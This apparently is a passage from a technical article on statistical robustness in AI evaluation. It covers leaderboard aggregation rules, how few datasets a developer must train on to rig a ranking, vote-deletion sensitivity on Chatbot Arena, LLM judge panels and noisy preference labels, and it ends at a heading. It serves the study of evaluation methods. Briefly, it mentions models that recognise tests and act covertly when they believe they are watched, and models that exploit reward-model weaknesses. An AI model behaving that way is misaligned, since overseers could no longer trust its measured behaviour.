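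An analyst can estimate how far individual items move by subtracting the effect of chance. Suppose a model attempts 500 tasks in three sets of runs, two with one wording and one with another, and each set includes 10 attempts at every task. The average squared difference in pass rates is 0.035 between the two sets with the same wording and 0.045 between sets with different wordings. If chance affects both wordings equally, the change in wording accounts for the remaining 0.010. The square root of 0.010 is 0.10, so the change moves a typical task's chance of passing by about 10 percentage points.

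This figure is an upper limit on the W2 distance between the two sets of underlying pass rates, because matching each task with itself may not give the smallest distance. With 500 tasks, the estimate of 0.010 has a standard error of about 0.004, so its square root could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.04 and 0.13.

Rewording makes some tasks easier and others harder, so the overall average may move much less than individual task scores do. The analyst can measure how much it moves by comparing the averages from several wordings. With six wordings, the estimated standard deviation of those averages is uncertain by about a third. A worst-case budget should be larger than any difference observed, because other people will use wordings that nobody tested.

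### What both methods miss

Neither auditing answers nor rewording questions reliably detects leakage or recognition of a test. If a model has memorised an answer, an auditor will agree that it is correct, and the model may recall it however the question is worded. A model that recognises a test may also do so under every wording. Auditors and scoring programs can also use the same wrong criteria for a good answer.

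New items can help detect leakage. Ku also used a 77-question test released after every model's training data ended. GPT-5 scored 98.7% on it and 98.8% on the older questions, so leakage probably didn't inflate its older score by more than a few points. Testing for recognition requires a different experiment, because a model can also recognize a new test as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work in which researchers inserted or removed thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning, and found that this changed how often the model acted covertly.

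## How should results from many tasks or votes become one ranking?

A leaderboard usually combines each model's scores on many tasks into one number and sorts the models by it. The theory so far treats scores as draws around one true value, with errors mixed in. Repeated runs of one task fit that description, but scores on different tasks don't, because a model can be good at law and bad at retrieval. A robust average discards an unusual task score whether it is an error or reflects a real strength or weakness of the model.

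Suppose two models take five tests:

| Model | Law | Maths | Chemistry | Code | Retrieval | Mean | Trimmed mean (α = 20%) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 68 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 72 | 74 | 75 | 76 | 78 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

B leads by the mean, and A leads by the other two averages. If a broken script produced the 20, A should rank first. If A can't find information in long documents, trimming has hidden its main weakness. The table looks the same in both cases, so someone has to read A's retrieval answers to find out which is true. Trimming also discards tests separately for each model, so the two models' trimmed means may not cover the same tests.

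Real models have uneven abilities. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on long inputs and found almost no relation between skill at code and skill at retrieval (rank correlation 0.07). It also ranked the models separately on basic operations, such as retrieval, and on applied work, such as answering questions. Some models' positions differed by up to 12 places between the two rankings.

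For this reason, *ATLAS* gives low scores more influence instead of trimming them. It combines three category scores with a harmonic mean, which divides 3 by the sum of their reciprocals. A model with category scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 54, compared with a mean of 70 and a median of 90.

### What leaderboards use

Reinforcement-learning researchers train agents by reward, often on video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, a trimmed mean with α at 25%, as a compromise between the mean and the median. It pools all runs of all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Game scores have no common maximum, so a few games in which an agent far outscores humans can dominate the mean. The median can stay the same even if an agent scores zero on nearly half the games.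 The interquartile mean reduces both problems, but it can still leave out a game that an agent always fails.

According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), many prominent language-model benchmarks use the plain, untrimmed mean by default, including MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects. MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into numerical representations, uses the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank on each task. When no scores are tied, the Borda count ranks models in the same order as their mean win rate, which is the share of models that each one matches or beats on a task, averaged over all tasks.

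Stanford's HELM benchmark originally ranked models by mean win rate because its tasks had different metrics, and averaging an accuracy with a quantity on another scale makes little sense. In 2025, HELM Capabilities switched to the mean score because, according to its developers, a win rate depends on which other models are compared and small changes in scores can affect it too much.

### How many tasks a developer must train on

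Gordienko and colleagues compare these rules by how easily a developer could cheat. They treat the models as candidates and each dataset as a voter that ranks them. A developer who trains a model on a dataset's test items moves it up in that voter's ranking without changing the order of the other models. Election researchers call this "shift bribery". Here it amounts to deliberate test leakage, or, in the terms used earlier, replacement corruption of one model's task scores.

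Their measure of robustness is the smallest number of datasets that a developer must train on to bring a given model to first place, counting a tie as success. In their experiments, training on a dataset raises the model's score there to 100% and changes nothing else. The calculation depends on the rule:

- Under the mean, the developer trains on the tasks with the most room for improvement. The gains must add up to the number of tasks times the gap between the model's mean and the leader's.
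- Under the median, the model must reach the best rival's median on about half of the tasks. The developer only needs to train on enough tasks to make up the shortfall.
- Under pairwise majority, the model must match or beat every rival on at least half of the tasks, though it may do so on different tasks for different rivals.
- Under the mean win rate, the model's average win rate must match or exceed that of every rival, and each task it takes over also slightly lowers the win rates of the models it passes.

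For the mean win rate and the Borda count, finding the smallest set of datasets needed is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. This gives little protection in practice, because Gordienko and colleagues used standard optimization software to find the exact answer for every model on two real leaderboards. One was HELM's version of MMLU, with 22 models, and the other was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks on which the Open LLM Leaderboard had scored 4,507 models. The table gives the number of datasets needed for the median model.

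| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Many of the 4,507 models are close variants from the same developer. When Gordienko and colleagues kept only the best model from each account, the figure for the mean win rate fell to 21 and the other figures didn't change.

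The median model is far from first place, though, and a developer with a strong model has more reason to cheat. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could rank first under the mean by training on five or fewer subjects, compared with two under the median and one under either the mean win rate or pairwise majority. These counts include the current leader, which needs no training, so no rival could reach first place this way under the last two rules. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models could reach first place by training on five or fewer tasks under the mean or the median, compared with 0.5% under the mean win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. The large advantage of win rates over pairwise majority therefore disappears among the strongest models.

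The assumptions also favour the cheater, because in practice leaked items may raise a score only partly, and training on them can make a model worse at other tasks. The study counts datasets regardless of size, although a developer might find one large dataset harder to train on than several small ones.

### Why the median's breakdown point didn't help

On BIG-Bench Hard, the median was slightly easier to manipulate than the mean, even though its breakdown point is one half and the mean's is zero. Breakdown points concern errors of unlimited size, but task scores can't exceed 100%, and a cheating developer only has to raise the model's average to the leader's.

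A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the leader scores 75% on each of 24 tasks, and a challenger has the same lower score on every task. Each task the developer trains on rises to 100%. The number of tasks needed to tie for first place is then:

| Rule | Challenger at 60% | Challenger at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 | 14 |
| Interquartile mean | 11 | 13 |
| Median | 12 | 12 |

Under the mean, a challenger with score t must train on a fraction (L − t)/(1 − t) of the tasks to match a leader with score L, and this fraction grows as the challenger gets weaker. Under the median, it must train on 12 tasks in both cases. With an even number of tasks, Gordienko and colleagues use the higher of the two middle scores, so once half the scores are 100%, the median is 100% whatever the others are. A breakdown point of one half therefore also means that training on half of the tasks is always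 enough, however bad the model is at the rest.

This limit explains the result on BIG-Bench Hard. No model can need more than 12 tasks when models are ranked by median, and the median model needs exactly 12. At least half of the models are therefore at the limit, which means they didn't reach the best rival's median on any task before training.

A strong challenger may need to improve on far fewer tasks. A model that already reaches the leader's median on 11 of the 24 tasks needs to reach it on only one more, which may take just a fraction of a point. Its mean could still be well below the leader's if its other scores are very low.

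The formula for the mean also gives a rough idea of why win rates are hard to manipulate, since they too lie between 0 and 1. On a leaderboard with thousands of models, the leader beats nearly every other model on nearly every task. Suppose, for illustration, that its mean win rate is 95% and the challenger's is 50%. The challenger then needs first place on 0.45/0.50, or 90%, of the tasks, which is 22 of 24, so perfect scores on a few tasks can't make up for ordinary ranks on the others.

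### Small shifts and extra models

The attack in this study changes a few task scores by a lot. Small changes to many scores would have a different effect, because a win rate ignores the size of each lead. Suppose 100 models are spread evenly over 50 points on one task and over 1 point on another. If a judge scores one model half a point too high on the second task, that model passes half of the field there. This error raises its mean win rate as much as a real 25-point gain on the first task would, but it raises its mean score only as much as a half-point gain on the first task would.

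Win rates therefore handle contamination of a few tasks well but a bounded shift badly, at least when some tasks barely separate the models. HELM's developers gave a similar reason for dropping them. Averaging the scores is safer against small shifts if the scores are on comparable scales.

A developer can also manipulate win rates without changing any score. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Perlitz and colleagues on adding models to a leaderboard. If a developer submits many slightly weaker copies of a model, the original beats all of them on most tasks and its win rate rises. A rival that is better on only some tasks beats the copies only on those tasks. Pairwise majority avoids this problem because the comparison between two models doesn't depend on any third model. However, it can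 produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, leaving no winner. Neither leaderboard that Gordienko and colleagues studied had a cycle at the top.

### When the rule changes the ranking

In some benchmarks the choice of average hardly matters. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on financial tasks that require many calls to outside tools. It ranked them by the mean of nine metrics, which range from the choice of tools to the quality of the final answer. Replacing the mean with the median only swapped the models in eighth and ninth place, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Similarly, switching *ATLAS* from the harmonic mean of its three category scores to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved no model by more than three places, though ranking by the worst category moved some by up to seven.

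The rankings in *FinTrace* are stable because the better models are better on most of the metrics, but the mean and the median still aren't interchangeable. Cao and colleagues illustrate the median's robustness with Claude Opus 4.6, which has a mean of 0.788 and a median of 0.828. If its pass rate fell from 0.530 to zero, the mean would drop to 0.729 and the median would stay the same. That robustness is a drawback in a financial benchmark, because the pass rate measures whether the final answer is correct. An assistant that chose its tools well but gave every client a wrong answer would keep its high median.

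The median does better elsewhere in the same table. Qwen-3.5-9B has perfect scores for avoiding repeated calls and unnecessary steps, mainly because it hardly uses the tools. These two scores help lift its mean to 0.412, while its median is about 0.29. It comes last by either average, but the median better reflects how badly it did. The high outliers here come from a flaw in the metrics, whereas a low pass rate would be a real failure.

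The choice of average mattered much more in *FLARE* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which ranks embedding models without labelled answers. These models turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. *FLARE* measures how well each model's output predicts the output of every other model, so with eight models, each gets seven scores. Jiang and colleagues combined the seven scores in different ways and compared the resulting rankings with rankings from labelled tests on 11 datasets.

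| Average | Rank correlation with labelled tests | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Trimmed mean (α = 10%) | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Jiang and colleagues explain that a few partner models with unusual outputs produce extreme scores, which are weak evidence about the model being evaluated. So the seven scores are much closer to noisy measurements of one quantity than the scores in law and retrieval are. They also have no fixed maximum, and both facts favour the median. Light trimming helped only a little, perhaps because 10% of seven scores is less than one score at each end.

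But the evidence is weaker than the first column suggests. Each dataset has only eight models, so a few swaps can change a rank correlation considerably. The ordinary correlations are almost equal, and on two of the 11 datasets another average did better than the median. Jiang and colleagues also chose the median after seeing these results, so its advantage may be smaller on new datasets.

### Rankings from pairwise votes

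Some leaderboards have no task scores at all. On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, users enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Each chatbot i has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Two chatbots of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. If one chatbot's strength is higher by 1, it has about a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 3, about a 95% chance. The fitted strengths are those that make the recorded votes most probable. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

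The fit works much like a mean. At the best-fitting strengths, each chatbot's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A vote's influence therefore depends on how far it departs from the prediction. If a chatbot has a 95% chance of winning, a win is 0.05 above its expected result and a loss is 0.95 below it, so a loss pulls its strength down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up.

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the leader. Their data from Chatbot Arena contain 57,477 votes from the period when versions of GPT-4 led the ranking. Testing every possible pair of votes would mean refitting the model about 1.65 billion times, and larger sets would be out of reach. Their method needs only a few steps:

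1. Fit the strengths to all the votes and find the two closest models on either side of the boundary, such as first and second place.
2. Estimate how much the gap between them would change if each vote counted slightly less. A derivative gives this for every vote without refitting.
3. Delete the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a chosen limit. These may involve any models, not only the two at the boundary.
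4. Refit the strengths to the remaining votes and check whether the order has changed.

The last step ensures that every reported reversal is real, although the method may miss some. Running the method on a dataset of about 50,000 votes takes less than three minutes on a laptop.

Deleting just two votes, or 0.003% of the total, moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both votes were losses to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B in 43rd place and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in 45th. Deleting three votes was enough to change the top five. The same test on other data gave these results:

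| Data | Votes or games deleted to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.2% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.3% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench compared only six models. Sensitivity depends strongly on the gap between the top two models, so that gap may explain much of the difference in robustness.

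These are worst cases, like the maximum bias calculated earlier. When Huang and colleagues instead deleted a random 1% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena, about 575 votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all trials. Deleting two votes could change which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena because the two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied, so the result is weak evidence about whether either was much better than the rest.

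A more robust fit, such as one that discards surprising losses, could remove votes like the two that were deleted, which GPT-5.1, used as a judge by Huang and colleagues, rated as atypical of what users would prefer. But it could also remove upsets that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. A chatbot with a 95% chance of winning should lose about 50 of 1,000 comparisons, and discarding those losses would make it look unbeatable. Some of the 50 voters may have clicked the wrong button, while others may have had a prompt that the weaker chatbot answered better. The result alone doesn't show which happened, as with model A's retrieval score.

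Reporting ties is a more modest remedy. Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, in which a model ranks below another only if its whole interval is lower, so several models can share first place. With these ranks, Huang and colleagues had to delete 29 votes instead of two to change which models were in first place. That is still only 0.05% of the votes, but the change is less dramatic because a model can join or leave a tie for first place with little change in its estimated strength.

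## How should the scores of several judges be combined?

On Chatbot Arena, each vote concerns a different prompt. Developers who need scores for thousands of answers often have several language models score every answer instead. The scores for each answer are repeated measurements of the same thing, so they fit the theory in the earlier sections better than scores in law and retrieval do. But a panel usually has only three or five judges, and results that assume unlimited data can be unreliable with so few.

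In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed PoLL, a "panel of LLM (large language model) evaluators" that averages the scores of several smaller models from different families. In their experiments, it matched or beat a single large judge. A single judge's biases, such as favouring long answers or its own writing, affect every score it gives, while the biases of different judges may partly cancel. Averaging also reduces random error. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors are independent, the error in the mean of three judges has a standard deviation of about 0.58 points.

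### How many judges a panel is worth

Language models learn from overlapping data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of every pair of judges have correlation γ, the mean of N judges is only as precise as the mean of this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

With γ at 0.49, three judges count as about 1.5 independent judges, and the typical error in the example is 0.81 points instead of 0.58. Thirteen judges would count as 1.9. The effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/γ, or about 2, however many join the panel.

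Acharya and colleagues found that judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. But the formula uses the correlation between errors, and two perfect judges would have perfectly correlated scores and no errors. The researchers also recorded whether each judge's scores were near the reference scores, which is closer to measuring error. The correlation between judges on this measure was 0.45 to 0.53. That also makes three judges worth about 1.5 independent ones, though this measure doesn't show whether two judges err in the same direction.

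*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for majority voting. Its panels provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and no way of weighting the judges could raise that number to three. Adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

### The geometric median

Acharya and colleagues kept PoLL's panel but replaced its mean with a robust average, and called the result RoPoLL. They apply Huber's contamination model to each judge and assume that the judge's genuine scores are right on average, though they may be imprecise. The false scores might be zeros that a program records when it can't read a judge's reply, or top marks that a judge gives to everything. The share of false scores, ε, may differ between judges, as long as the average share is below one half.

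Judges often score several attributes of an answer, such as helpfulness and correctness. RoPoLL treats each judge's scores as a point and finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. For a single attribute, this is the ordinary median.

Suppose an answer deserves 2.5 for both helpfulness and correctness on a scale from 0 to 4. Two sound judges give (3, 3) and (2, 2), and a faulty one gives (0, 4).

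| Rule | Combined scores | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.67, 3.00) | 0.97 |
| Median of each attribute | (2.00, 3.00) | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | (2.05, 2.56) | 0.45 |

Taking the median of each attribute separately misses the fact that the same judge gave both extreme scores. No formula gives the geometric median directly in general, but a computer can find it in microseconds:

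1. Start from the mean.
2. Weight each judge by 1 divided by the distance between its scores and the current estimate.
3. Take the weighted mean as the new estimate, and repeat until the estimate stops moving.

In the example, the first round moves the estimate from (1.67, 3.00) to (1.87, 2.80), because the faulty judge is farthest away and gets the smallest weight. The program sets a minimum distance to prevent division by zero if the estimate equals a judge's scores.

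If a fraction ε of the judges' scores can be anywhere and the rest are within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median is within r(1 − ε)/√(1 − 2ε) of the truth. With one faulty judge in three, this bound is about 1.15r. Some methods have better guarantees for large samples, but they first average the data in blocks, which is pointless with three judges.

### Results with injected errors

Acharya and colleagues tested RoPoLL with 13 open-weight judges, from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, which they combined into panels of three. They used 1,000 answers from HelpSteer 2, which people had rated on five attributes, and 1,000 from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had rated on four. They also used 100 pairs of answers from HelpSteer 3, where people had said which answer they preferred. For each answer, they gave each judge's scores up to a 50% chance of being replaced by false ones.

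| Injected error | False scores | RoPoLL's error compared with the mean's |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 for every attribute | Within 0.3 points |
| Inverted | The true scores, mirrored on the scale | Within 0.3 points |
| Random extremes | The lowest or highest possible score, at random for each attribute | About 19% lower |
| Off the scale | Numbers that are usually far outside the scale | Up to 540 times lower |

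The 19% figure comes from a panel with 38 billion parameters in total, tested on HelpSteer 2 with 30% of scores corrupted. The panel's root-mean-square error was 1.18 points with RoPoLL and about 1.45 with the mean. Under the same attack, Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55. There were no other judges' scores to offset its false ones, so the comparison is weak evidence of which would be better at judging real answers.

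Without injected errors, RoPoLL's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and typically about 1% higher. The mean also did slightly better when the injected scores were the true scores plus unbiased random noise, as theory predicts. Every rule became more accurate as these noisy scores replaced more of the judges' real scores. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the judges' own errors must have been larger than that or more often shared between judges.

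The size of the panel explains the small differences under zeros and inverted scores better than the reason Acharya and colleagues give, which is that the mean is preserved on a bounded scale. False zeros do lower the mean, because zero is the bottom of the scale. Suppose three judges are perfect except that each independently records a 0 with probability ε. The median is wrong only if at least two of them fail, which has probability 3ε² − 2ε³, but it is then off by the entire true score. The mean is wrong more often than the median, but usually by less.

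| Chance that each judge fails | Root-mean-square error of the median | Root-mean-square error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 1.39 | 1.20 |

These figures are for a true score of 3. The two rules are equally accurate when ε is exactly 1/6, whatever the true score is. With five judges, they are equally accurate when ε is about 24%. The median's breakdown point of one half is therefore a poor guide for a small panel. Even if judges fail much less than half the time, two of three will sometimes fail together. RoPoLL did better under random extremes because two false scores often lie on opposite sides of the sound one, which leaves it in the middle.

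### Is the mean's error unbounded?

Acharya and colleagues prove that any amount of contamination can bias the mean without limit, however large the panel. But their proof relies on false scores far outside the scale, and a range check limits this bias to the contamination rate ε times the scale's width.

RoPoLL's largest advantage over the mean depends on scores that a range check would catch. If the true score is 2 on HelpSteer 2's scale from 0 to 4, each injected number has only about a 6% chance of falling within the scale, and each false set contains five such numbers. With 40% of the scores corrupted in this way, the mean's error was about 4,951 points and RoPoLL's was about 9.2. Giving every answer a 2 would have produced a smaller error than either method. Real judges on HelpSteer 2 did sometimes give scores outside the scale, but no recorded score was below −1 or above 4.

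Parser failures are a more realistic kind of contamination. On HelpSteer 2, the program couldn't read an average of 0.59% of the judges' replies and recorded them as zeros. On HelpSteer 3, the average was 3.4%, and Gemma-4B, the smallest judge, failed on 33% of answers. A failure rate of 0.59% can lower the mean score on HelpSteer 2 by at most 0.024 points, but a single failure can change one answer's score much more. If two judges give an answer a 4 and the third judge's score is falsely recorded as 0, the mean is 2.67 and the median is 4, so the median is useful to someone who filters answers one at a time.

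But a program can detect a parser failure and keep it out of the average. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score medical answers for harm. When the program couldn't read a reply, it asked the same model again with a simpler prompt, up to twice. About 2.2% of the 99,715 scores came from these retries, and no request failed three times. However, the last prompt offered only LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH, and the program counted HIGH as 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a judge answering that prompt couldn't report severe harm.

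*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) used five models as judges to estimate whether an order for synthetic DNA was hazardous. It replaced failed and out-of-range scores with a neutral 0.5, dropped the highest and lowest of the five scores, and averaged the other three. If four judges score an order near 0.9 and the fifth fails, the 0.5 is the lowest score and is dropped. But if the four disagree, the 0.5 may stay in the average as though the fifth judge had been undecided.

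### Leniency that judges share

All the false scores in the main RoPoLL experiments were artificial, except the parser failures. Acharya and colleagues call a large test on natural failures the most important next step.

In Acharya and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback, three Claude models scored answers below the reference on every attribute, by 0.5 to 0.8 points for truthfulness. Several small open models scored about as far above it. Acharya and colleagues describe these natural errors as contamination, but they fit bounded shift better, because each judge is a little too strict or too generous on answers in general. The reference scores came from GPT-4, so part of the difference may be GPT-4's own leniency.

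The effect of such habits depends on who is on the panel. Suppose each judge is always off by a fixed amount:

| Errors of the three judges | Error of the mean | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7, 0, +0.6 | −0.03 | 0 |
| −0.7, +0.6, +0.6 | +0.17 | +0.6 |
| +0.6, +0.6, +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

If two of three judges are lenient and the third is strict, the median is one of the lenient scores, whereas in a mean the strict score would partly offset them. If all three are equally lenient, every rule, including the geometric median, gives a score that is too high by the same amount, as with the generous scoring program in the trading game. Having each judge score some answers whose correct scores are known, and subtracting its average error before combining the scores, corrects for this.

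Subtracting an average doesn't help when judges make the same mistake about a particular answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with a cheaper kind of judge called a decision model. In 73 of the 84 cases where a decision model was confidently wrong, the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer. In one set of comparisons, that median never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because it was chosen using the same data.

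### How much the rule changed legal scores

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as lawyers. Each model interviewed a simulated client and wrote a legal memo, and GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the work against lists written by legal experts. The benchmark took the median of the three judges' scores, unless the model came from the same company as one of the judges. In that case, that judge didn't score the model, and the benchmark averaged the other two scores.

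Zhang and colleagues compared the median with the mean on 168,383 scores for which all three judges were available. On two of the measures, whether the model asked the right questions and whether the memo covered the right legal issues, switching between them would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall score for legal reasoning would have changed by 0.038 on average. By comparison, Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which rank eighth to tenth, are within 0.009 of each other. But the changes for individual consultations may go in both directions and partly cancel in a model's average, so the ranking could be more stable than one would expect from these numbers.

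The comparison measures how far apart the two rules are, but not which is closer to the truth. Zhang and colleagues prefer the median because it works like a majority vote. If two judges give a 1 and the third gives a 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a score that no judge gave. That is a good reason to use the median if each item needs a verdict. For a leaderboard that averages thousands of scores, the 0.67 does no harm and preserves the judges' disagreement.

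The median of three judges' overall scores can also differ from the score produced by a majority vote on each item. Suppose a memo has to cover three issues, and each judge finds that it covers only one, but each picks a different one. Every judge gives a score of 1/3, so the median is 1/3. No issue has a majority, so voting on each item gives a score of 0.

Excluding judges made by the same company as the model being scored prevents them from favouring it, but it also means that different panels score different models. Suppose one judge is 0.06 too strict, another is accurate and the third is 0.06 too lenient. The median of all three is accurate. Dropping the strict judge makes the average of the other two 0.03 too high, and dropping the lenient one makes it 0.03 too low. Models from the strict judge's company would then gain 0.06 over models from the lenient judge's company, which is more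 than the 0.032 gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in fourth and fifth place.

When a panel has an even number of judges, the two middle scores can also differ, and the result then depends on whether the analyst takes the lower score, the higher one or their average. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, panels of four judges split evenly on 7.4% to 22.9% of the pairs they compared.

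### When two of five jurors see harm

The median of five judges is common in safety work because two bad judges can't control it. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa used it to score 2,849 of Ministral-14B's answers to medical questions. Five models scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including false information, loss of privacy and psychological harm. An answer counted as Critical if the median for any kind of harm reached 0.4. Critical answers made up 13.4% of the answers to questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam.

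Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa wrongly state that if two of five jurors are unreliable, the result equals the median of the three reliable ones. Suppose the reliable jurors give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the two faulty ones give 1.0. The median of all five is 0.6, while the median of the reliable three is 0.2, so the faulty jurors have caused a harmless answer to be rated Critical. The median does guarantee that two faulty jurors can't move the result outside the range of the other three scores, and this guarantee is stronger the more closely those three agree.

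The median also limits the influence of the two unusual jurors when they are right. If two jurors notice a dangerous dose and give 0.9, and the other three miss it and give 0.1, the median is 0.1. The mean is 0.42, which would count as Critical. No rule can distinguish faulty jurors from observant ones from the scores alone.

Taking the median undermines one argument for using a panel. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa found that the jurors had different specialities, and argue that together they detect more kinds of harm. But if only one or two jurors detect a harm, the median discards it. Nemotron-30B's scores for privacy harm were 2.33 times the jury's average, yet privacy led to only one Critical verdict among all 2,849 answers. Nemotron-30B may have detected real problems or flagged ones that weren't there, and the study had no labels from physicians to show which.

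Ministral-14B was also one of the five jurors, so it scored its own answers. It was the most lenient juror, with an average score of 0.07 compared with 0.16 for Gemma3-27B, the strictest. Its score equalled the median 70.6% of the time (counting ties), more often than any other juror's, so taking the median would not remove its leniency as an outlier.

A majority can also be wrong in the other direction. One exam question described a girl with fever, a rash and an enlarged liver and spleen after a trip to Indonesia. Ministral-14B answered that the cause was the typhoid bacterium. The other four jurors gave this 0.5 to 0.7 for false information, mostly because it didn't discuss alternatives, and Ministral-14B gave its own answer 0.3. The median was 0.6, so the answer counted as Critical. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa note that the case is a textbook description of typhoid and that the verdict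 may be a false alarm. One of the four jurors had returned the prompt's placeholder text instead of a reason, but the program could still read its score and counted it.

If the aim is to find answers that a physician should review, the second-highest of the five scores is a reasonable alternative. It would flag any answer that at least two jurors consider harmful, and one erratic juror still couldn't flag an answer alone. Two erratic jurors could, and the physician would have more answers to read.

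## Which assumption should a training reward rest on?

Developers also use scores and votes to train models, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a number, so that the Bradley-Terry formula used on Chatbot Arena predicts these choices. Training makes high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without the penalty, a model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

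Some of the recorded choices may be mistakes, such as misclicks, which cleaning deals with by discounting extreme examples. Even if all the choices are accurate, future users may want something different, and hedging prepares for that by giving extreme examples more weight.

A loss measures how badly a model predicts one recorded choice. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 11, so the mean is 2. Cleaning might drop the 11, which lowers the average to 1. Hedging might move a tenth of every example's weight to the worst one. That example then has 19% of the weight, and the average rises to 2.9.

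Both results come from Huber's mixture with ε = 0.1. Cleaning treats the data as the damaged mixture Q and finds the lowest-loss P that could lie behind it. Hedging treats the data as P and finds the highest-loss Q that could come next. The loss of 11 doesn't show which is right, because it could come from a misclick or from the only example of a group of users the model serves badly.

### Discounting flipped labels

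Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the choices themselves. For each pair of answers, it calculates a margin

m = β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]

Here w is the answer the person preferred and l is the other one. The model being trained gives an answer probability π, the original model gives it probability π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. Each training step increases the margin m with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(m).

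This makes DPO sensitive to flipped labels. If a model assigns a 99% probability to the better answer being preferred, DPO weights the gradient from a correct label by 0.01 and the gradient from a flipped label by 0.99.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, want a label's pull to fall to zero as the label becomes less plausible. They prove that DPO and four of its variants lack this property. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the pull by σ(m)^γ for a chosen γ > 0. With γ = 1, the pull of the flipped label drops from 0.99 to 0.0099, while a pair the model finds evenly matched has a pull of 0.25. Huber's loss limits the pull of a distant score but doesn't reduce it to zero.

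The trained model gives flipped labels a low probability, so Fujisawa and colleagues could also use it to find those labels and estimate ε without any labels known to be correct. They found substantial noise in Anthropic's HH dataset, a widely used collection of human preferences, and removing the pairs that the model flagged improved the results of several training methods.

The method assumes that a model with the true preferences would give flipped labels a probability near zero. That is reasonable if one answer is clearly better. But if two answers are almost equally good, a flipped label has a probability near one half, which doesn't show that it is wrong. And an accurate label from someone with unusual tastes looks like a mistake.

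### How much corruption a reward model absorbs

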